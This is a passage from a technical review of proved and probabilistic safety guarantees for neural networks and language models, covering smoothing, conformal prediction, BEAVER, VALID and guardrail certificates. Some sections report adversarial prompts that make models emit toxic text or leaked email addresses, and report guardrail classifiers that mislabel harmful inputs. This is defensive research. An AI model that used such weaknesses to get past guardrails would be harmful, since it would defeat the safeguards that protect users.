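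| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Stated ranges of flight conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Each colour value within 1/255 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera movements of about 0.01 millimetres |
| Generated road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Small ranges of distance and scenery |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | From one pixel value to all of them |

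The table lists the problems that the contest set, whether or not any tool solved them. VGG16 was the largest network, and its easiest specifications allowed only one pixel to change. The control benchmark, by contrast, required proofs over every state in a bounded space, but its networks had at most a few thousand parameters.

A verifier can handle a network with tens of millions of parameters more easily if only a few inputs vary. The generated road images, for example, depend on one distance and four numbers that control the scenery. The verifier can split this five-dimensional region many times, which would be infeasible if thousands of pixels varied. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and real cameras may produce others.

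Hu and colleagues' billion-parameter image classifiers are much larger than any of these, but they don't need a verifier because their architecture fixes the sensitivity bound in advance. A verifier can also analyse a network trained without verification in mind.

For language, the contest's main benchmark verifies a small classifier rather than the language model itself. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. The classifier, which has 128 hidden units, then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. Kaulen and colleagues explain that each input region is the smallest box around the vectors of several rewordings of one sentence. A proof covers every vector in the box, but the vector of a new rewording can fall outside it, where the proof doesn't guarantee how the classifier will label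 it.

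## Certificates that hold with a stated probability

Probabilistic guarantees can cover much larger systems than verifiers can, including language models with 70 billion parameters. The randomness may come from noise that the method adds, the inputs, the examples used for calibration, or the sampling of words from the model. A certificate's usefulness depends on which of these is random.

### Randomised smoothing

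Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. To classify an input x, the new classifier makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the original network on all of them. It returns the most common class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the exact guarantee for this procedure.

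Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy falls in the most common class, A, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same as long as the input moves by less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

To derive the formula, suppose the input moves by a vector δ of length r, so that the noisy copies spread around x + δ instead of x. The points that the original network labels A made up a share pA of the old copies. How small could their share of the new ones be? At any point z, the new density divided by the old one is

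exp((δ·(z − x) − r²/2)/σ²)

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. In the worst case, the network labels A exactly those points where this ratio is lowest, which are all the points on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To hold a share pA of the old copies, the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The move brings the centre of the copies closer to it by r, so A's share falls to

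Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

By the same argument, the rival's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Class A wins as long as its share is larger, and solving that inequality for r gives the radius. The derivation also shows that Φ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so smoothing bounds sensitivity without requiring any knowledge of the network's weights.

The running example becomes a classifier if we label an input "high" when f is at least 1 and "low" otherwise. At (1, 0) the output is 2, so the label is "high". With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of this input is "high" with probability 0.867, and the radius is

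R = 0.25 · (1.11 + 1.11) = 0.555

The original network is less stable than the smoothed classifier. At (0.45, 0), which is 0.55 away, f equals 0.9 and the network's label is "low". The smoothed classifier still outputs "high" there, because about 52 per cent of the noisy copies have f ≥ 1. The certificate holds only for the smoothed classifier, so an engineer who certifies that classifier but installs the original network has no guarantee.

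For a large network, nobody can compute pA exactly. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, explain how to estimate it by sampling and then replace the estimate with a cautious lower limit, usually from the Clopper–Pearson method for proportions. If an engineer accepts an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each certificate has at most that chance of being false. This chance comes from the random noise in the samples. A true certificate covers every change within the radius, including any that an attacker chooses.

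The number of samples also caps the radius we can certify. Even if all of 10,000 noisy copies fall in class A, we can be 99.9 per cent confident only that pA is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the cap rises only to 3.8σ.

These figures use the simpler radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), which assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining probability. This formula gives no certificate when pA is 0.5 or less, whereas the full formula gives a radius of 0.18 for pA = 0.45, pB = 0.2 and σ = 0.5. However, the full formula needs reliable limits for several classes at once, so the accepted error rate must be divided among them. Delattre and colleagues report that some earlier papers divided it by two regardless of the number of classes, which can make the real error rate higher than the stated one. Dividing by the number of classes is safe but overly conservative for ImageNet,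 which has 1,000. Their own method groups the unlikely classes together, so the error rate is divided fewer ways.

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists results for plain smoothing on handwritten digits. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 69.0 per cent at a radius of 0.75 and zero at a radius of 1. With σ = 0.5, it was 70.6 per cent at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, some digits had certificates at a radius of 2.25, but the smoothed classifier got only 77.0 per cent right at a radius of zero, compared with 97.4 per cent for σ = 0.5.

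Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, at a time when no other certified method worked on that dataset. Their method needs a network that classifies noisy images well. More recent systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and can then use an ordinary pre-trained classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a classifier that labels 88.6 per cent of clean images correctly.

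Smoothing with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only a ball around the input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other noise distributions that researchers have developed for regions of other shapes, and cites a line of negative results on smoothing.

### The probability that a random input breaks a rule

Smoothing adds noise to protect against every small change to the input. Probabilistic verification instead treats the input as random and tries to prove that an unmodified network meets a specification with at least a chosen probability.

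The running example satisfies f ≤ 1 with probability 11/16, or 0.6875, when its inputs are uniformly random. A verifier can compute this probability with the linear bounds and case splits it would use for an ordinary proof. Before any split, the bound f ≤ x₁ + 2 guarantees f ≤ 1 only when x₁ is −1, which has probability zero. The bound f ≥ 2x₁ shows that f exceeds 1 whenever x₁ exceeds 1/2, so the probability that f ≤ 1 is at most 3/4. Splitting on the signs of the hidden units z₁ and z₂ brings the lower and upper bounds on this probability together at 11/16.

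| Splits | Proved lower limit | Proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 |
| Sign of z₁ | 0.333 | 0.719 |
| Signs of z₁ and z₂ | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

The first row already disproves a claim that f ≤ 1 holds with probability 0.8. A claim of 0.6 needs both splits.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, automate this procedure for ReLU networks. The program keeps a list of cases, each with a lower and an upper limit on its probability. It repeatedly splits the case with the widest gap between these limits until the totals show whether the property holds with the required probability. They prove that the method is sound and complete if the program computes each case's probability exactly. In their experiments, it estimated these probabilities by sampling, with a confidence above 99.99 per cent for nearly all problems, so the result depends on chance in the estimate as well as in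 the input.

Each problem was to decide whether a correctly classified input would keep its classification with probability at least 0.95 after Gaussian noise was added. BaB-prob's main competitor was PV, the program from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, which splits the input region instead of the hidden units. On classifiers of handwritten digits with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, BaB-prob decided 57 per cent of the problems within two minutes and PV decided 7 per cent. The next table compares the better of BaB-prob's two versions with PV on networks from the 2025 verification contest.

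| Benchmark | Inputs | Decided by BaB-prob | Decided by PV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 48% | 92% |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2–5 | 100% | 92% |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 99.8% | 42% |
| Digit networks rewritten by ReluSplitter | 784 | 100% | 19% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 3,072 | 57% | 7% |

A problem counts as decided whether the program proved or disproved it, so these percentages do not measure how safe the networks are. PV's better result on collision avoidance fits the earlier observation that splitting the input region works well for networks with few inputs.

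A proof at the 0.95 level allows up to one input in twenty to fail. It also depends on the assumed input distribution. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately and can always pick (1, 1), where the running example outputs 2.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an error band around a network's predictions without analysing the network at all. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, mention its success in medical diagnostics and autonomous systems. The engineer runs the trained network on n new examples with known answers and records the size of each error. To cover a share 1 − α of future cases, the width q of the band on each side is the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new input x, the prediction set contains every answer within q of f(x), and

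P(the true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 examples, including the new one, is equally likely. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

The 90 per cent coverage is an average over random draws of both the calibration examples and the new example. For a particular calibration set, the true coverage may be above or below 90 per cent, typically by about three percentage points with 99 examples.

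The band can achieve its average coverage and still fail for most members of a group. Suppose a medical network's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for adults and between 0 and 10 for children, and one patient in ten is a child. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, q is 0.989. The band then covers 98.9 per cent of adults but only 9.9 per cent of children, although overall coverage is the guaranteed 90 per cent.

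If a clinic where half the patients are children starts using the network, overall coverage falls to 54 per cent, even though the network is as accurate for each group as before. The guarantee no longer applies because the new patients are not exchangeable with the old ones. Similarly, a band calibrated on the small proteins in Ziomek and colleagues' experiment would carry no guarantee for the large ones.

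Separate calibration for adults and children restores 90 per cent coverage in both groups, with bands of 0.9 on each side for adults and 9 for children. But the engineer has to know in advance which groups matter and have enough examples from each.

### Limiting the probability of a single response

A language model samples each token at random, so one prompt can produce many responses. Because normalisation just before the logits leaves every token with some probability, a proof can show only that an unwanted response is rare.

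Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, want to keep a chatbot on one subject whatever prompt it receives. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model G, trained only on text about that subject. The main model L reads the prompt x and proposes a response y of N tokens. The software returns y only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

where the designer chooses k. Otherwise L proposes another response, and after T failures the system declines to answer.

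On any one attempt, L proposes y with probability L(y|x), and the software accepts it only if that probability is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Over T attempts, the probability of returning y is therefore at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The guide never sees the prompt, so this limit holds for every prompt, including any attack that someone invents later.

In the largest test, L was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that answered medical questions, and the guide had 184 million parameters. Two smaller tests used a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Emde and colleagues chose k so that the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of on-topic responses. With that k, 95 per cent of the off-topic responses they checked in each test had a probability provably below 10⁻¹⁰.

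Tighter limits make the system less useful. Without any restriction, the medical model scored 73.4 per cent on a standard set of questions. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic response in the test set it scored 66.7 per cent, and with 10⁻¹⁰ it scored 47.7 per cent.

The limit applies to each response separately. For a service that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one response from a forbidden set per year, Emde and colleagues recommend a limit of about 10⁻⁹. That is roughly right if the set contains a single response, but if it contains 1,000, the certificate allows about 315 forbidden responses a year. Real sets of off-topic responses are far larger, because each response can be worded in many ways.

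Adding up the limits for all off-topic responses of a given length rarely gives a useful total. Setting k to 5.35 best separated medical responses from others. For responses of 20 tokens, 2^(kN) is then about 10³², so the total is useful only if the guide gives all the off-topic ones together a probability below 10⁻³². Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list all those responses, and they check their certificate on a finite dataset instead.

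The guide can also make errors because it assesses a response without the question. For example, "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about tax reports, but a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower.

### Bounding all the responses to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes an automatic check. The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token, and one run of the model gives the probability of every branch at one point. The program always extends the most probable unfinished response. When a response is complete, the program checks it and adds its probability to the "passed" or "failed" total.

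Suppose the responses that passed have a total probability of 0.55 and those that failed have a total of 0.15. The responses that make up the remaining 0.30 could pass or fail, so the probability of passing lies between 0.55 and 0.85. These limits hold with certainty no matter when the program stops, and the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens.

The tests covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The toxicity prompts combined openings likely to lead to toxic text with instructions designed to elicit it. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if the response passed with probability below 0.9, and safe otherwise. The results cover 300 prompts.

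| Model | Average limits on the probability of passing | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68–0.91 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.57–0.79 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004–0.39 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.03–0.32 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.02–0.24 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. Drawing whole responses at random and adding up their probabilities also gives valid limits, but that method found far fewer risky prompts (34 instead of 279 for Llama-3.3-70B).

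The responses had at most 32 tokens, about one long sentence, because the tree grows too quickly for longer ones. The results hold for one way of sampling tokens, known as temperature 1, and other settings need a new proof. The program also needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models. The check itself may also be wrong, since for toxicity it was another neural network.

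Wadhwa and colleagues extended their analysis to many prompts by drawing prompts at random from a large collection and verifying each one. Because the prompts are sampled, the conclusion holds with a stated confidence. In a privacy test, they found with 95 per cent confidence that, for every model, at least 42 per cent of the adversarial prompts were risky, meaning that the model revealed a leaked email address more than one time in ten. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but its detailed results show a minimum of 27 per cent for insecure code and 14 per cent for toxicity.

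Two of the tested models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the insecure-code task, some of this reasoning contained draft code that passed the check. In 22 per cent of those cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other, the program proved that the final answer would fail with a probability above 0.1, which reading the reasoning would not have revealed.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute only a lower bound on the probability of harm. They search for harmful responses to a prompt and add up the probabilities of those they find, so the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the highest bound was about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which means a million identical requests would produce at least one harmful response on average.

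Ordinary sampling would almost certainly miss an event this rare. With the same amount of computation, Nazeri and colleagues could draw only about 12 responses from Microsoft's Phi-4 in a typical test. All were harmless, but with so few responses, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of harm was still 26 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 3.7 million harmless responses in a row.

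Wadhwa and colleagues point out in a later revision of their paper that a lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead estimates the probability of harmful outputs. Such an estimate may be closer to the truth than a proved bound, but it can be too high or too low.

### Certificates that trust a guardrail

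Kang and colleagues' C-SafeGen works with longer responses and doesn't need access to the model's weights. A guardrail, a separate model that scores text for safety, checks each claim as the language model writes it. If a claim looks unsafe, C-SafeGen deletes it and the language model generates another.

One way to certify a system is to run it on a set of calibration prompts and average the guardrail's risk scores, which lie between 0 and 1. A statistical formula turns this average into an upper limit on the expected risk that holds with a chosen confidence. If 1,000 prompts have an average risk of 0.02, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.03.

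Their theorem limits the average risk, although it reads as a limit on the risk of an individual response. Its formula uses only the average score, which can be low even when some responses are very risky. If 2 per cent of responses score 1, the highest possible risk, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.02. The limit also holds only for new prompts that resemble the calibration prompts. A new style of attack breaks that assumption, as the children did in the medical example.

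The guardrail's mistakes also make the certificate less reliable, because a harmful response that the guardrail labels safe lowers the measured risk. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in three guardrail classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text. They took the internal vectors that each classifier computes for known harmful prompts, drew boxes around them, and used a verifier to check whether the classifier labels every point in a box as harmful. Every box they tested contained a mislabeled point, although the classifiers had done well in ordinary tests. Some of those points may not correspond to any prompt a person could write, so the result doesn't prove that an attacker can reach them.

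## How far proved bounds lie from typical behaviour

A proved upper bound can lie far above a network's usual output for two reasons. The bound may be loose, meaning that it exceeds every output the network can produce on the input region. The true worst case may also be far above the average output because extreme outputs are rare, with only a few inputs producing them.

The running example, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has a true maximum of 2 and an average of 2/3 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

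| Method | Proved bound | Looseness | Rarity | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Splitting into cases | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Better algorithms can remove the looseness, but no verifier can reduce the rarity, because it depends only on the network and on how often each input occurs. Retraining the network or changing the mix of inputs can change the rarity. For example, the output is always 2 on the right-hand edge of the square, where x₁ = 1, so a system that receives only those inputs has an average output equal to its worst case.

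In the version with layer normalisation, x₂/√(x₂² + ε), nearly all of the gap between the bound and typical outputs exists because the bound is loose. The fixed-weight formula limits the output's size to 2, but the true limit is 1, and the average size over the square is 0.997 for ε = 0.00001. For the read-out from 4,096 units with RMS normalisation, the bound is almost exact but, as calculated earlier, 64 times the typical output for a vector in a random direction. The factor of 316 in the layer-normalisation theorem is harder to attribute to either a loose bound or a worst case far from typical outputs, because that requires knowing the largest average prediction for a particular dataset.

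### Limits from both sides

For a large network, an attack can give a lower bound on the true worst case. If the attack finds an input that produces an output of 1.8, and a verifier proves that no output exceeds 3, the true worst case lies between 1.8 and 3.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), the same kind of gradient search that α,β-CROWN uses to look for counterexamples. On the running example, PGD reaches 2 from any starting point where at least one ReLU is active. In the remaining quarter of the square, both ReLUs output zero and the gradient is zero, so PGD stays at its starting point. An engineer who ran PGD only from (−0.5, 0) might conclude that the output never rises above 0.

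Attacks on real networks fail as well. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) review contradictory claims about whether very large networks are easier to fool. Some of the evidence came from PGD alone, without any check that the attack had worked. Gupta and colleagues ran their own tests using AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks with one random search, and a tool that detects attack failures. The larger networks were more robust. But the tool detects only known kinds of failure, so accuracy under attack is still only an upper limit on accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

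Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured both limits in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, using handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each pixel could change by a stated fraction of its full range. The percentages below are shares of the test images.

| Training | Pixel change | Wrong without any change | Wrong after PGD | True error, from an exact solver | Not certified by the best single-unit relaxation | Not certified by a fast relaxation |
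|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.1% | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.3% | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On a proved bound | 0.1 | 4.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The exact solver had a time limit of an hour, so it gave only a range for two of the networks. For the network trained on attacked images, the best relaxation failed to certify 61.6 per cent of the images, although at most 34.4 per cent were vulnerable. The looseness of the relaxation therefore accounts for at least 27 percentage points. The rise in error from 3.3 per cent to at least 16.3 per cent reflects the rarity of harmful changes, since the network classified the extra images correctly until someone searched for such a change.

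Salman and colleagues also compared how large a change each method could certify. For networks trained in the ordinary way or on attacked images, the certified change on ten digits was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change PGD found that caused an error. On ten colour photographs from CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Untrained networks with random weights gave similar results, so ordinary training does not seem to make the bounds loose.

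### How tight sensitivity bounds are

The steepest slope found between two inputs gives a lower limit on a network's true maximum sensitivity, which can be compared with the proved upper bound. Losch and colleagues look for the steepest slope among pairs of training examples, dividing the change in output by the change in input. Leino and colleagues searched with an optimiser in 2021 and obtained these figures for their certified classifiers.

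| Dataset | Proved constant | Steepest slope found | Slope as a share of the constant | Average steepest slope near a test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 83% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 70% | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 47% | 0.8 |

The true constant lies between the first two figures in each row, so the MNIST bound is at most about 21 per cent too high. For ordinary networks, the proved constant was potentially orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope found.

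A loose constant lowers certified accuracy, because an input is certified only if its margin exceeds the constant times the radius. The next table gives accuracies from the same 2021 experiments at a radius of 0.14.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
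| Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Leino and colleagues | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

The certified CIFAR-10 classifier's true robust accuracy lies between 58.4 per cent, the certified figure, and 69.2 per cent, its accuracy under PGD attack. Leino and colleagues calculate that replacing the proved constant with the steepest slope found would raise certified accuracy to about 64 per cent. This would not be a sound certificate, but it shows that overestimating the constant explains at most half of the 11-point gap. Some of the rest probably comes from using one constant for every input, although the network is much flatter near most test images. PGD may also have missed some errors.

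In the five years since these results, Hu and colleagues have used billion-parameter classifiers to raise the certified accuracy of this kind of network on the full ImageNet collection.

Depth makes the product of layer constants a much looser bound. Delattre and colleagues compared this product with the steepest slope they could find close to an image. For ResNet-110, an ordinary image classifier with 110 layers, the product was 23 billion and the steepest slope found was 235. An average excess of 18 per cent per layer is enough to produce this difference of about 100 million times. Part of the difference may not be looseness, since the network may be steeper elsewhere. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small constant, the product was 37 and the steepest slope found was 22.

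With randomised smoothing, too, certified accuracy can fall below accuracy under attack. In the same 2025 paper, Delattre and colleagues found this gap for a smoothed LiResNet on CIFAR-10 attacked with PGD. They attribute part of it to the smoothing theorem, which has to hold even for a classifier that jumps abruptly from one class to another at the worst possible place. A real classifier often changes more gradually. When they took its estimated slope into account, the calculated radii grew and the gap narrowed. The new radii are not certificates, though, because the search for the steepest slope can miss steeper places. The accuracy under attack was also probably a little too high, because PGD was not aimed at the smoothed classifier.

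The smoothing bound is almost tight on the running example. The certified radius at (1, 0) is 0.555, and the smoothed classifier's answer changes at a distance of about 0.575. The boundary between "high" and "low" is nearly straight there, which is close to the theorem's worst case.

### Why relaxations stay loose

Salman and colleagues identified the convex relaxation barrier, the limit on methods that treat each unit separately, and proved that it applies to a large family of verifiers, including CROWN. The same limit applies to methods that work with the dual, a standard way of restating an optimisation problem, which some researchers had hoped would do better.

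For real networks, Salman and colleagues computed the best bound that the barrier allows, which took more than 22 years of processor time spread over 1,000 machines. The uncertified share was only modestly lower than with the fast method, for example 61.6 per cent instead of 71.3 in the table above. No other program of the same type could have closed the gap, because the barrier limits them all.

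Errors also feed on one another as they pass through the layers. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the upper line is furthest from the true function at zero, where the distance is

−l·u/(u − l)

For a range of −2 to 2, this error is 1. If loose bounds in earlier layers widen the computed range to −4 to 4, the error is 2, which in turn widens the ranges in the next layer. A wider range can also make a stable unit look unstable, so the program relaxes a unit it could have treated exactly.

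One way past the barrier is to consider all of a unit's inputs together instead of only their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops such a relaxation and a fast algorithm that beats the strongest method restricted by the barrier. The idea works perfectly on the running example. Since x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ lies between −1 and 1,

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂

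Adding these gives f ≤ 2, which is exact, without any splits and without considering the two ReLUs jointly.

Bounding several units jointly can also overcome the limit on bounding each unit separately, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that joint bounds have a limit too. In their example, the first layer and its ReLUs map a square of inputs to pairs (u₁, u₂) that form a small triangle at the origin with a spike along each axis, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum over these pairs is 1. But any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the expression equals 0. A convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, however many units it bounds jointly.

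Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Relaxations that span several layers can avoid this failure, but Mao and colleagues show that inserting enough layers that pass their input through unchanged makes any method fail if it spans only a fixed fraction of the network's depth. They call this the universal convex barrier.

The theorem covers relaxations used alone, and splitting into cases still gives exact answers. Mao and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of cases in branch and bound is never higher with the best layer-by-layer relaxation than with single-unit bounds. In one of their examples, it is exponentially lower. But this relaxation takes far longer to compute for each case, so the proof is not necessarily faster.

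### Training networks that are easy to verify

Certified training tightens the bounds by changing the network instead of the verifier. While ordinary training lowers the loss on each example, certified training uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the loss over the whole region around the example, and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. This trains the network to be accurate and also makes it easier for the relaxation to bound tightly.

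Interval propagation is a crude relaxation that gives very loose bounds for most networks, but training can find networks for which the bounds are much tighter. Salman and colleagues cite 2018 work by Gowal and others, which trained networks with interval propagation and, after careful tuning, reached the best verified accuracy of its time.

However, a network that is easy to verify may be less accurate. Suppose the running example's outputs are the correct answers, and training replaces that network with 2·ReLU(x₁). Interval propagation gives the new network's exact output range, 0 to 2, so the bounds have zero looseness. But the new network ignores the second input, so its answers are too low by 1/6 on average and by as much as 1 at (0, 1).

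The digit classifiers that Salman and colleagues tested also made more errors on unaltered images as the pixel change used in certified training increased.

| Pixel change | Wrong without any change | True error | Not certified by the best single-unit relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 0.2 | 15.7% | 36.3% | 37.5% |
| 0.3 | 39.2% | 59.9% | 60.2% |
| 0.4 | 68.0% | 83.2% | 83.6% |

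The last network's bounds are almost perfectly tight, but it misclassifies two out of three unaltered digits. These networks were very small, and larger ones trained this way can be more accurate. Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier lost about nine percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

Some of the gap may come from the relaxation. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions a network can represent while a given relaxation still bounds it exactly. According to Mao and colleagues, its main result is that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs can have exact single-unit bounds. For instance, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the larger input. Its maximum for inputs between 0 and 1 is 1, but the single-unit bound is 1.5, while a joint relaxation gives exactly 1. Mao and colleagues therefore suggest that certified training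 with joint relaxations could work better, though they leave practical algorithms to future work.

The loss function can also distort a classifier's decision boundary. Losch and colleagues trained classifiers on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. When they set the margin too wide, the loss from Leino and colleagues' method produced an almost straight boundary, which cannot separate the crescents. Losch and colleagues' own loss still produced a reasonable curve.

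Prach and Lampert doubt that robustness has to reduce accuracy. They argue that a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist, because people recognise objects accurately and small changes to a picture do not fool them. They attribute the loss of accuracy to a shortage of training data.

### Attackers, chance and scale

Researchers disagree about whether the worst case is the right thing to measure. If an attacker can choose the inputs, rarity offers no protection.

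When inputs arise by chance, the probability of an extreme output matters more than its size alone, and this probability varies enormously. The running example's output is above 1.9 on 2.6 per cent of the square, so a controller that fed it ten random inputs a second would get such an output about every four seconds. For a read-out from 4,096 normalised units, a vector in a random direction has a probability below 10⁻²⁵⁵ of reaching even half the bound, so a designer who planned for the full bound would be preparing for an output that chance alone would never produce.

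However, real inputs are rarely this random. The vectors inside a trained network do not point in random directions, and a sensor stuck at its maximum could send x₁ = 1 all day, which would keep the running example at its worst case. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, gives a similar reason to care about the worst case: a shift in the inputs can make rare failures much more common.

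Rare failures also matter more when a system is heavily used. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that heavy use can make a low-probability event eventually certain. A failure that affects one request in a million happens about ten times a day in a service with ten million daily requests. Training doesn't necessarily prevent such failures, because it minimises the average loss, and rare inputs contribute very little to that average.

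A worst-case proof is therefore most useful against attackers and in systems where a single extreme output would be intolerable. For other uses, a proof or estimate of how often the network fails may be more informative, if someone can describe the inputs the network will receive.

### Proofs of average performance

A proof can bound a network's average output instead of its extremes. In the running example, the linear bound f ≤ x₁ + 2 holds at every point of the square. Since x₁ averages zero, the mean of f is at most 2. The joint bound f ≤ x₁ + 1 lowers this limit to 1. Also, f is at least max(0, 2x₁), which averages 1/2. The mean therefore lies between 1/2 and 1, and its exact value is 2/3. Proving these bounds requires no splits, but it assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over the square.

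*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, applies this approach to small transformers that find the largest number in a list. The aim is to prove a lower bound on the share of lists that the model gets right. The obvious method is to run the model on every list, which takes 16.8 million runs even for lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each.

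A shorter proof relies on an explanation of how the model works. Suppose the model attends more to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to most. A program can compute from the weights how much more attention one number gets than another, for only 4,096 ordered pairs. It then uses a worst-case bound for everything the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is wrong, the proof is still sound, but the bound on accuracy will be loose.

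Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the model made shorter proofs possible, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The tightness of a bound can therefore serve as a score for the explanation behind it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use and cites two follow-ups, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025).

The main obstacle to tight bounds is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors, small deviations in the weights that follow no pattern anyone can explain. A proof has to cover the case where they all shift the output in the same harmful direction. For example, 10,000 independent errors of 0.001 each could add up to 10, but with random signs their total is typically about 0.1. The bound is then 100 times larger than the typical total, and such gaps build up through the calculation.

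So far the method has worked only on toy problems. The models had a single attention layer, with no layer normalisation or feed-forward layers. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could assume typical errors instead of the worst possible ones. That would give tighter figures, but they would be heuristic estimates rather than proved bounds.

### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton estimate, without proving a bound, how often a language model produces a particular token when its prompts are drawn from a known distribution. They study outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Unlike in methods that bound the responses to one prompt, the prompt here is random and the model always outputs its most probable token.

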